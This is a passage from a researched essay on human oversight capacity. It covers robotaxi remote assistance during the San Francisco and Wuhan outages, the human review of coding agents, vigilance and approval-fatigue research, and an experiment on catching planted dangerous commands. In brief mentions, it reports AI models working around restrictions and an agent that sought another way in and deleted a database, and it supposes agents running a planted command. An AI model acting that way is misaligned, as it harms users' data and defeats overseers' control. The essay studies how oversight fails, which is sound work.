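But Waymo's staff only answer requests, so nobody watches 43 cars. The fleet presumably includes cars that are charging, parked or under repair, so the number of active cars per person is lower. The 70 staff also include the team that handles collisions and towing, whose cases probably take much longer than a question about a blocked lane.

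Staff time per ride is a clearer measure because it doesn't depend on how many cars are parked. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of staff time a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so it had at most 106 seconds of staff time available per ride. Staff spent some of that time waiting for requests, so the average ride must have received less help than that. The average doesn't show whether most rides needed a few seconds of help or a few rides needed a great deal.

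Suppose one person oversees 43 cars, all of them on the road, and each request takes 20 seconds of that person's time. By the formula, if each car asked for help once every 14 minutes, the person would be busy for the whole shift. To keep the person busy only half the time, each car could ask no more than once every 29 minutes. Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars ask. In its letter to Markey, Waymo also treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, though it gives the size of the staff and the fleet.

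Waymo says its cars ask for help less often per mile as the software improves, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. The number of cars per person could therefore keep rising without making anyone's job harder.

Ratios from different companies are hard to compare. Waymo's letter contrasts its service with those of American and Chinese companies that use remote driving. If a company's staff drive the cars, even occasionally, they do a different job from Waymo's staff.

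Zoox manages the workload more directly by tracking how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, bringing in more people, moving sessions to another centre or making fewer robotaxis available. This is a better safeguard than a fixed number of cars per person, because the same 43 cars might need little help one evening and a great deal the next.

### Why longer runs barely help with software agents

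Suppose a coding agent works for 30 minutes, and a developer then needs 10 minutes to review the result and give it another task. The fan-out is 30 ÷ 10 + 1, or four agents. A later model can work alone for four hours, but it produces so much more code that the review takes an hour. The fan-out is now 240 ÷ 60 + 1, or five, so the developer can oversee only one more agent even though each runs eight times as long.

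The ratio barely changes because review time grew almost as much as run time. If review always takes a quarter as long as the agent's work, the fan-out is five whether the agent runs for four hours or four days. Fan-out depends on how much human attention each hour of the agent's work requires.

| Agent's run | Developer's time per run | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes of review | 4 |
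| 4 hours | 1 hour of review | 5 |
| 4 hours | 1 hour of review, 30 minutes of planning | 3.7 |
| 4 hours | 10 minutes of review | 25 |
| 3 minutes | 10 minutes of review | 1.3 |

These cases are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is. In the third row, the longer task also needs a detailed plan, as the robot that took instructions in formal logic did, so the developer can oversee fewer agents than in the first row. In the last row, an agent ten times as fast does the original half-hour task, and it needs another review almost as soon as the developer has given it a new task.

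Starting more agents doesn't raise this limit. If the developer in the first row runs eight agents, each one works for 30 minutes, then waits 40 minutes for a ten-minute review. The developer still reviews six results an hour, the same as with four agents. To keep all eight working without a break, the developer would have to accept another ten results an hour without reading them.

Review time doesn't always grow with the amount of work. If a reliable test can show whether a program is correct, checking a day's work may take no longer than checking a minute's. A simple change that an agent repeats in 200 files may also be quick to check, because the developer can look for files that don't fit the pattern. But when an agent makes many connected design decisions, review time could grow faster than the work, since each decision may affect the others. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues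 interviewed also had to reread code after every round of fixes, so a single task could need several reviews.

Switching between agents also takes effort. A developer with five agents on one project can keep much of the same background in mind. Five agents on unrelated projects are like a mixed fleet of robots, because the developer has to recall a different task before starting each review.

A developer could reach the 25 agents in the fourth row with better tests or clearer summaries, but also by reading less. The formula gives the same answer in each case because it doesn't account for whether the developer catches mistakes. An automated reviewer could also reduce the time the human spends, but safety would then depend on what that reviewer misses.

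None of these experiments shows how many software agents one person can safely oversee. The robot results range from less than one per person to 174, and they come from people doing very different jobs. At best, fan-out is an upper limit on how many agents a person has time to oversee.

To find how many agents one person can safely oversee in a particular kind of work, researchers would have to give people different numbers of agents, hide known faults in the agents' work, and measure the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. Measuring only output would be a mistake. In the drone study, output per drone was less than 4 percent lower with ten drones than with five, but the pilots' awareness of the drones was 27 percent lower.

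## What happens when many machines need help at once?

Waymo's average of 43 cars per person is comfortable only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,500 cars each ask for help once every 30 minutes, for unrelated reasons such as a double-parked van or a fallen branch. They would send about 50 requests a minute on average, and although the number would vary by chance, it would stay below about 72 in nearly every minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, 36 people could answer 72 a minute, so a manager who looked only at ordinary weeks might think a staff of 70 was twice what the company needed.

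Cars that run the same software in the same city may need help for related reasons. A power cut can darken hundreds of traffic lights at once, and the cars will respond to each one in much the same way. If every car then asks for help six times as often, requests rise from 50 a minute to 300.

A larger fleet makes this danger harder to see. Unrelated requests average out, so a fleet four times as large has random surges only about twice as large, and its control room can run with fewer spare people per car. But a shared cause raises the number of requests in proportion to the fleet.

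### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog.

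Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, describe the afternoon. Waymo (2026) gives the company's account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's, drawing on police, fire and emergency dispatch records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cope well for several hours. |
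| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and replies slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
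| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day. |

The worst two hours for the city came after Waymo stopped offering rides. The cars stayed on the streets because they still had to finish trips and then park or drive to a depot, often past more dark traffic signals. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told city supervisors that the company didn't cancel trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

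The backlog also affected Waymo's hotline for first responders. Between about 3:00 and 8:00 pm, emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

Accounts of the scale differ. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo reported in its filing 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, but only 829 cars that entered the blackout area between noon and 11 pm, so SFCTA's figure is almost certainly for stops, not cars. Some of those stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA counted at least 63 retrievals, and Waymo counted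 62. The city recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo knew of two.

City records list 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They are probably incomplete, because staff were dealing with the emergency and not documenting robotaxis. In seven of the incidents, a stalled Waymo car blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

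At a hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologized and took responsibility for the poor communication. The supervisors asked how long cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff Waymo had for its fleet, and when it would have more capacity. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose these details. Waymo did repeat its figure of about 70 remote assistants. When a supervisor objected that some were in the Philippines, Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said their location "had no implications" for the outage, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is plausible, since the cars were waiting for a free person, not the network.

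### A queue with 70 people and 1,500 cars

Such a queue can form quickly. As a rough example, suppose 70 staff each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 8,400 an hour. If a blackout leads each of 1,500 cars to ask for help every five minutes, the staff receive 18,000 requests an hour. The backlog then grows by 9,600 an hour, or 160 a minute.

These rates are invented. The real ones are not public, as the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) complained in its filing. The alliance competes with Waymo for passengers, but it is right that the company did not disclose the number of requests or the response times.

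The backlog would soon grow more slowly, because a car waiting at one dark signal cannot reach the next one and ask again. Suppose each car drives for five minutes after an answer before it needs another. The staff release 140 cars a minute, so 700 are driving at any moment and the other 800 are standing still. Of those 800, 70 are getting an answer and 730 are waiting in the queue for a little over five minutes each.

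| Situation | Cars standing still | Average time in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 70 staff, 30 seconds per answer, 5 minutes between requests | 800 | 5 minutes 13 seconds |
| The same, with 140 staff | 136 | Close to zero |
| The same, with 10 minutes between requests | 100 | 13 seconds |
| The same, with 60 seconds per answer | 1,150 | 15 minutes 26 seconds |

Random bunching would make the real waits somewhat longer. In this example, doubling the staff and halving the requests work about equally well, and either nearly clears the streets of stalled cars. But the last row is a warning, because answers probably take longer in a blackout, when staff must judge a street full of stalled cars rather than an empty junction. Every extra second lengthens the queue, and the stalled cars then create more congestion, which can cause more requests.

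The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking each other in pictures of the blackout. He suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He also speculated that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests had made the delays worse than a staff shortage would have. If staff answer 730 cars in the order they asked, the one in front of an ambulance waits five minutes along with the rest. Moving that car to the front of the queue takes no extra staff, provided somebody knows where the car is.

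Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. The timing supports his view, since Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and the queue in the invented example reaches hundreds of cars within a few minutes. Mary Cummings, whose research on waiting drones corrected the simple fan-out formula, argued that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Roy, 2025, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*). Backup staff would help only if they could start within minutes.

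### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police reported a "suspected system failure" and no injuries. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the number of cars at over a hundred, though Baidu has not confirmed a figure.

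Passengers who tried to get help had very different experiences. One man spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes, much of it stopped on an elevated ring road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026) reports that nobody answered his calls to customer service, and that after about half an hour a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Another passenger said the system cut off each of his emergency calls and that he had to phone customer service more than 20 times, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A third waited ten minutes before pressing the emergency button, then within seconds reached a person who told him he could get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

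The cause is less certain than many reports suggest. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, inferred from so many cars stopping together that they had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than had a driving software failure. The recorded message and the support staff's explanations are consistent with this, but neither is a technical finding. Shuzhi Yanjiushe (2026), in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, states as fact that the cars lost their connection and stopped as a precaution, but gives no source. City officials promised in April to publish the results of an investigation. In September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu still had not disclosed the cause, although the service had partly resumed a month earlier, mostly in outlying districts.

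If Zhu is right, Wuhan's cars could not reach the remote staff at all, whereas San Francisco's cars could reach them but the staff could not keep up. More assistants in Wuhan would therefore have made no difference to the driving, though they might have answered phone calls. The cars would have needed a way to pull over by themselves. According to Shuzhi Yanjiushe, a draft national standard that Chinese officials completed in June would require the car's own system to handle the situation when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

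In both cities, the cars' cautious response caused much of the trouble. Stopping and waiting is only a nuisance when one car does it, but a hundred cars doing it can close a road, trap passengers in moving traffic and delay an ambulance. Several cars in Wuhan were hit from behind, judging by videos that Wang Zhen describes. Smith has argued for years that the standard definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum for what counts as safe. He thinks a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

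### Does asking less often repair oversight?

Waymo changed both the supply of help and the demand for it. On the supply side, it told supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline dispatchers more training and begun sorting problems by priority. Cooper could not tell them how many people it had added. From July 1, 2026, California law requires that first responders be able to reach a human operator on the hotline within 30 seconds.

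To reduce requests for help, Waymo's staff can now mark a region as blacked out. Cars there receive that information and send fewer requests about dark signals. Jain said that "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to Frances Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

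This could improve oversight. Staff who answer the same question hundreds of times probably add little after the first few answers. A person who marks the region makes one decision, with far more information about the outage than any single car has. Staff also answer the remaining requests sooner. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks during early deployment, and its cars may no longer need them.

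It also reduces oversight, because nobody now looks at many of the individual junctions. Whether that matters depends on how often remote assistants used to answer "no" and what would have happened if the car had gone ahead. If they rejected one request in 10,000, and the car would have noticed the problem anyway, the check was a waste of time. But Waymo has removed a valuable check if they rejected one in 50 because a police officer was directing traffic or a fire engine was approaching. Waymo has not published the rejection rate. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show whether the check was needed, because they include crossings where a person had confirmed that it was safe.

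The change also creates a new way for cars to fail together. Previously, an assistant who misjudged a scene misdirected one car. Now, if somebody marks the wrong region, or the instruction works badly at one kind of junction, every car in the area may make the same mistake.

Most importantly, the remedy deals only with dark traffic lights, and the next surge may have another cause. On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor then asked California for statewide robotaxi standards covering major events and emergencies. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).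 A blackout marker doesn't help with flooded streets or dead batteries. To handle causes it has not anticipated, Waymo would need spare staff or a quick way to clear the roads.

### What could synchronise software agents?

Software agents can share far more than robots on the same street do. Thousands may run on the same model, log in through the same service and read the same documents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of such systems.

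The best documented evidence is of models sharing a behaviour, not of many agents suddenly needing help at once. For example, Anthropic's models worked around restrictions in several separate incidents. The three cases below are hypothetical and describe what could happen if a common cause affected many agents at the same time.

- **A model update.** A company switches 1,000 agents to a new version overnight. If the new model proposes more actions that need approval, all the agents' overseers face longer queues the next morning. If it has a new fault, the same bad action may appear in hundreds of unrelated projects.
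- **A failed service.** A login system stops accepting credentials, and every agent that depends on it gets stuck. Some ask for help, while others look for another way in, as the agent at PocketOS did before it deleted the database. One such agent is an incident that a developer might catch. A few hundred could do damage in many places before anyone had understood the first case.
- **A misleading document.** Many agents consult the same installation guide, which contains an outdated command or one that an attacker has planted. They all propose to run it. An overseer who sees the same request for the fortieth time may take its familiarity as a sign that it is safe.

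The second and third cases can cause harm without producing a queue. In San Francisco, the surge in the cars' requests for help showed Waymo that something was wrong. Overseers get no such warning when agents follow a bad document without signaling uncertainty and their actions don't require approval.

When software agents ask for help, a company can group identical requests, let a person investigate the common cause, and pause all the affected agents in the meantime. Paused agents may leave some work half-done, but they don't block an ambulance as a stopped vehicle can. Grouping requests is a better use of a person's time than judging each one separately, but it only works if the tool can identify related requests.

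Without grouping, overseers can easily clear the queue by reading each prompt faster, but this is dangerous. Suppose five people oversee 200 agents and spend 15 seconds on each permission prompt, so they can answer 20 a minute. Normally each agent works for 20 minutes between prompts, and the team keeps up. Then a shared service fails, and each agent needs approval after every two minutes of work. Soon about 160 agents are idle, and each prompt waits nearly eight minutes before anyone reads it. If the five people cut their reading time to three seconds, they can answer 100 prompts a minute and the queue disappears, but they are then skimming prompts when the shared fault makes careful reading most important.

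## Does a person who rarely needs to object keep paying attention?

Overseers have a reason to skim when the queue is long, but their attention can also fail when it is empty, in two ways that are easy to confuse.

People who watch for rare signals get worse at detecting them over time, which is called vigilance decrement. It affects people with too little to do, such as a guard watching a security screen on a quiet night. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after many harmless ones, and it instead affects people who are kept busy, such as a developer who has clicked "approve" sixty times since lunch.

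An alarm would help the guard, who could then stop staring at the screen. Every permission prompt is already an alarm, so the developer needs fewer prompts or better ones.

### Watching a screen where nothing happens

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

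Mackworth built a large dial with a single pointer that moved in small steps, about one a second. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and volunteers had to press a button whenever they saw a double step. A session usually lasted two hours. The volunteers' accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then declined more slowly. Later researchers found similar declines in many other tasks. The decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

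Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call this one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but psychologists still disagree about the cause. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* explains that some think watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Others think it is so undemanding that people respond automatically and their minds wander. A simpler display should help if watching is too demanding, but could make things worse if it is too dull.

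According to the National Academies, people also detect fewer signals when the harmless events around them come faster, even if signals make up the same share of events. A developer who watches an agent's output scroll past would therefore probably miss more problems as the agent gets faster, besides having less time to react.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied Mackworth's results to automated factories and aircraft. Bainbridge thought it "humanly impossible" to keep watching for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm had to do it. But somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen the system run well for a long time will not be watching closely enough. One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down the readings at intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

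### Why people miss rare dangers even when they look

A developer answering permission prompts is more like an airport baggage screener than one of Mackworth's volunteers. The screener has to decide about every bag, although nearly all are harmless.

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it rarely appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1 percent of trials as when they appeared in half. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

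Experts have the same problem in their everyday work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during normal screening, where cancer was rare, than in the single session, where half the cases had it.

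These people may see as well as before but demand more evidence before they object. Suppose a developer finds dangerous commands, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious than harmless ones. A developer who objects to everything above the midpoint between the two averages will stop 84 percent of the dangerous commands and object needlessly to 16 percent of the harmless ones. Raising that threshold by one standard deviation reduces needless objections to about 2 percent of harmless commands, but it also reduces the share of dangerous commands stopped to 50 percent.

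Raising the threshold for objecting is sensible when danger is rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the lower threshold leads to about 159 needless objections per 1,000 commands, and the higher one to about 23. At the higher threshold, the developer can tell dangerous commands from safe ones as well as before, but misses about three times as many of the dangerous ones.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that no target was present. Professionals shifted toward that answer about as much as novices did. People's ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller than the paper's average, because the smaller studies reported more extreme results, which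 can happen when researchers publish mainly their striking findings.

The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Developers probably get similar feedback from permission prompts, because nothing breaks each time they approve a harmless command.

The same change in threshold also explains much of the vigilance decrement, according to the National Academies. People often stay alert but learn that signals are rare. Their perception seems to decline only when a task is very demanding, such as one with faint signals, fast events or a lot to remember. So the idle guard and the constantly busy developer may go wrong partly for the same reason.

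This suggests that remedies that simply make people look for longer are unlikely to work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review several that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they had not looked at. In their own experiments, planting extra targets helped people find rare ones, but mainly those that resembled the planted targets.

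### Remote assistants answer instead of watching

Robotaxi companies largely avoid the vigilance decrement because their remote assistants answer requests instead of watching for rare events. The car's software watches for those events, as Bainbridge recommended.

Staff can still get tired, and Markey asked the companies what they do about it. The replies published with Interiano's letter give working hours for four of the seven companies.

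| Company | Shift | Breaks | Checks and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation | Records every session and investigates errors |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Turns badly handled sessions into training simulations |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Audits selected sessions weekly and takes staff off duty for coaching |
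| Waymo | Typically 9 hours | Staff can log out whenever they are tired | Suspends certification after mistakes and recertifies everyone every six months |

The companies have other measures too. May Mobility's staff answer a questionnaire before each shift about whether they are sober and well rested, and a manager assesses them. Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Aurora bans retaliation against anyone who reports being tired, which matters because a tired worker who fears losing pay has a reason to stay at the desk.

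Schedules alone don't show whether staff make more mistakes on Aurora's 12-hour night shifts than at May Mobility, which gives breaks every 75 minutes. Aurora's staff might answer two requests an hour and May Mobility's forty. A useful comparison would need the share of wrong answers in each hour of a shift, and none of the letters includes it.

Breaks reduce tiredness, but a well-rested remote assistant can still expect the next request to be like the last hundred. Motional's staff approve plans that the car proposes, and May Mobility's can approve its proposed driving choices. If the car's plan is nearly always fine, these jobs are much like answering permission prompts, and the staff could develop approval fatigue even with enough breaks.

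Training may do more than rest to keep people attentive. The National Academies' review found that people who first practised with frequent signals kept doing better when the signals later became rare. A company could therefore fill its retraining sessions with scenes in which the car's plan is wrong. Waymo already trains staff on recordings of real events, though it does not state in its letter how many of those events require a refusal.

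Some companies also measure how fast their staff work. Waymo assesses both correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long its staff take to connect and to resolve a request. Speed matters to passengers waiting in a stopped car. But when nearly every request deserves approval, an assistant who skims could score well on both speed and correctness until a bad plan arrives.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

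People who oversee software agents have many more chances to form the habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts by reflex.

An approval rate in the high nineties reveals little about a developer's attention unless somebody knows how many of the requests deserved a refusal. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a developer who read every word and judged perfectly would approve 99.9 percent of them, while one who read nothing might approve 100 percent.

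Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate at which they reject single actions, so the same people can still object. A plan usually appears before much work has been done, and it describes an approach the developer may have an opinion about. A prompt to run one command gives the developer less to disagree with.

But the two rejection rates measure different things. Someone may reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library or leaves out a feature, without seeing any danger in it. The 39 percent rate shows that people engage with plans. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise exercised much of their control before the agent started. But the rate doesn't show that people would notice a harmful step buried in a plan.

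Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered programs that can run arbitrary code, so in practice they approved almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's 97 percent figure therefore excludes the requests that users had chosen not to see.

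*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, which supports the view that prompts drive people to stop reviewing. Another category, with 31 reports, involved prompts that didn't make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still not learn of the danger.

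*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that developers review approval requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and also when they rely on watching the agent's output and interrupting it. Both are hypotheses for later research. If the second is right, combining approval requests with live monitoring could weaken one of them, because each gives the developer a reason to rely on the other.

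### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Testing whether people read the prompts requires planting a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this on a large scale and published the results in August 2026.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so no dangerous command ran even if the tester approved it.

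Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that checks an agent's actions in place of a person, and it stopped 937, or 89 percent. The automated reviewer alone stopped 800 commands, and the human alone stopped six.

| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
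| Human approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the human and the automated reviewer to approve every command would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6 percent. The human check would have added about half a percentage point to what the automated reviewer stopped alone.

These testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, or 5 percent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. When two checks tend to miss the same things, they protect much less than you would expect from their separate catch rates.

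The testers also got worse over a session. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers' rate fell by more than two thirds, far more than the 10 percent that Mackworth's volunteers lost in half an hour.

But the decline explains very little of the overall result. If the testers had kept stopping 17 percent of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, preventing only about 36 of the 910 misses. Most testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session, before they had much time to get tired, also approved it.

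They may have brought the habit from other work, not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic's results don't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Fewer prompts might break a habit, but a developer who doesn't understand a command needs a clearer description of what it will do.

It is also uncertain whether answering more prompts caused the decline. Anthropic does not state whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If the people who reached 50 prompts were also those who clicked fastest, some of the difference between early and late prompts would come from differences between people rather than from how long they had been working.

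The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the human catch rate. The testers had no data of their own to lose and didn't know the project as its owner would, so a developer guarding a live database might do much better. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted command was meant to be obviously dangerous, while real mistakes, such as the deletion at PocketOS, can look routine.

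Each tester also saw only one planted command. That makes the experiment realistic, because repeated dangers would have put people on guard, but it means the results describe only the group. They cannot show whether a few careful people would catch nearly everything while the rest catch nothing, or whether everyone would catch about one in seven, a difference that matters to an employer choosing reviewers.

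Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The sample is large enough that chance would probably shift the human rate by only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the company chose the commands and decided what counted as clearly dangerous. It also did not report how many harmless commands the automated reviewer stopped in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Even so, 13.6 percent is low enough to be worrying unless the bias was very large.

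### When asking more often catches less

If every prompt uses up some attention, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation to explore this. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones through and sends the others to a person. The person's reliability depends on how many requests have already come:

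*reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity), but never above 1 or below 0.2*

With a capacity of 25, the person judges the first 25 requests perfectly. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each request, to 60 percent at the 45th and 20 percent at the 65th, and stays at 20 percent after that.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions by coding agents and varied how many of them the guard sent on.

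| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through | Dangerous actions that got through when the guard sent everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending the person every action was worse than sending about two thirds of them. The guard lets dangerous actions through itself when it sends too few, but sending too many wears the person out before many of the dangerous ones arrive.

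As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. Nobody fitted the formula to real reviewers. The actions were also unusual, because two thirds of them were dangerous enough to need approval or a block. In everyday work, where nearly all actions are harmless, the best share to send for review could be much lower.

Suppose, in a more ordinary case, that an agent takes 200 actions in a day and four of them are dangerous. A reviewer with Turan's capacity of 25 who has to judge all 200 will catch about 38 percent of the dangerous ones on average. If a filter instead sends the reviewer only 40 actions, including 90 percent of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stays fresh enough to catch 94 percent of the dangerous actions that arrive. Together, the filter and reviewer stop about 85 percent of all the dangerous actions.

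In this example, the filter is worth using only if it sends the reviewer at least 40 percent of the dangerous actions. If it sent only 30 percent, the filter and reviewer together would stop about 28 percent, which is less than the reviewer would stop by looking at everything.

Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's testers performed. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous actions during the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that. A reviewer who judged all 200 actions would then catch about 8 percent of the dangerous ones, and a reviewer who used the good filter would catch about 15 percent. Asking less often is worthwhile because it nearly doubles the catch rate, but most dangerous actions still get through because even a fresh reviewer seldom recognises them.

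The filter might help more than these figures suggest, because it also makes dangerous actions a larger share of what the reviewer sees. Of the original 200 actions, 2 percent were dangerous, compared with 9 percent of the 40 that reached the reviewer. The research on rare targets suggests that this increase would make people more willing to object, an effect that Turan's formula leaves out.

### Does relying on agents erode the skill to oversee them?

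An overseer can pay close attention and still lack the skill to act. Bainbridge argued that automation causes this by taking away the practice that maintains people's skills.

Her example was a plant operator who has to change a setting by hand. An experienced operator makes a few small adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots, then overcorrects, and makes the output swing back and forth. Because such skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

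Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they understand a process best by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later operators would never get to learn those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

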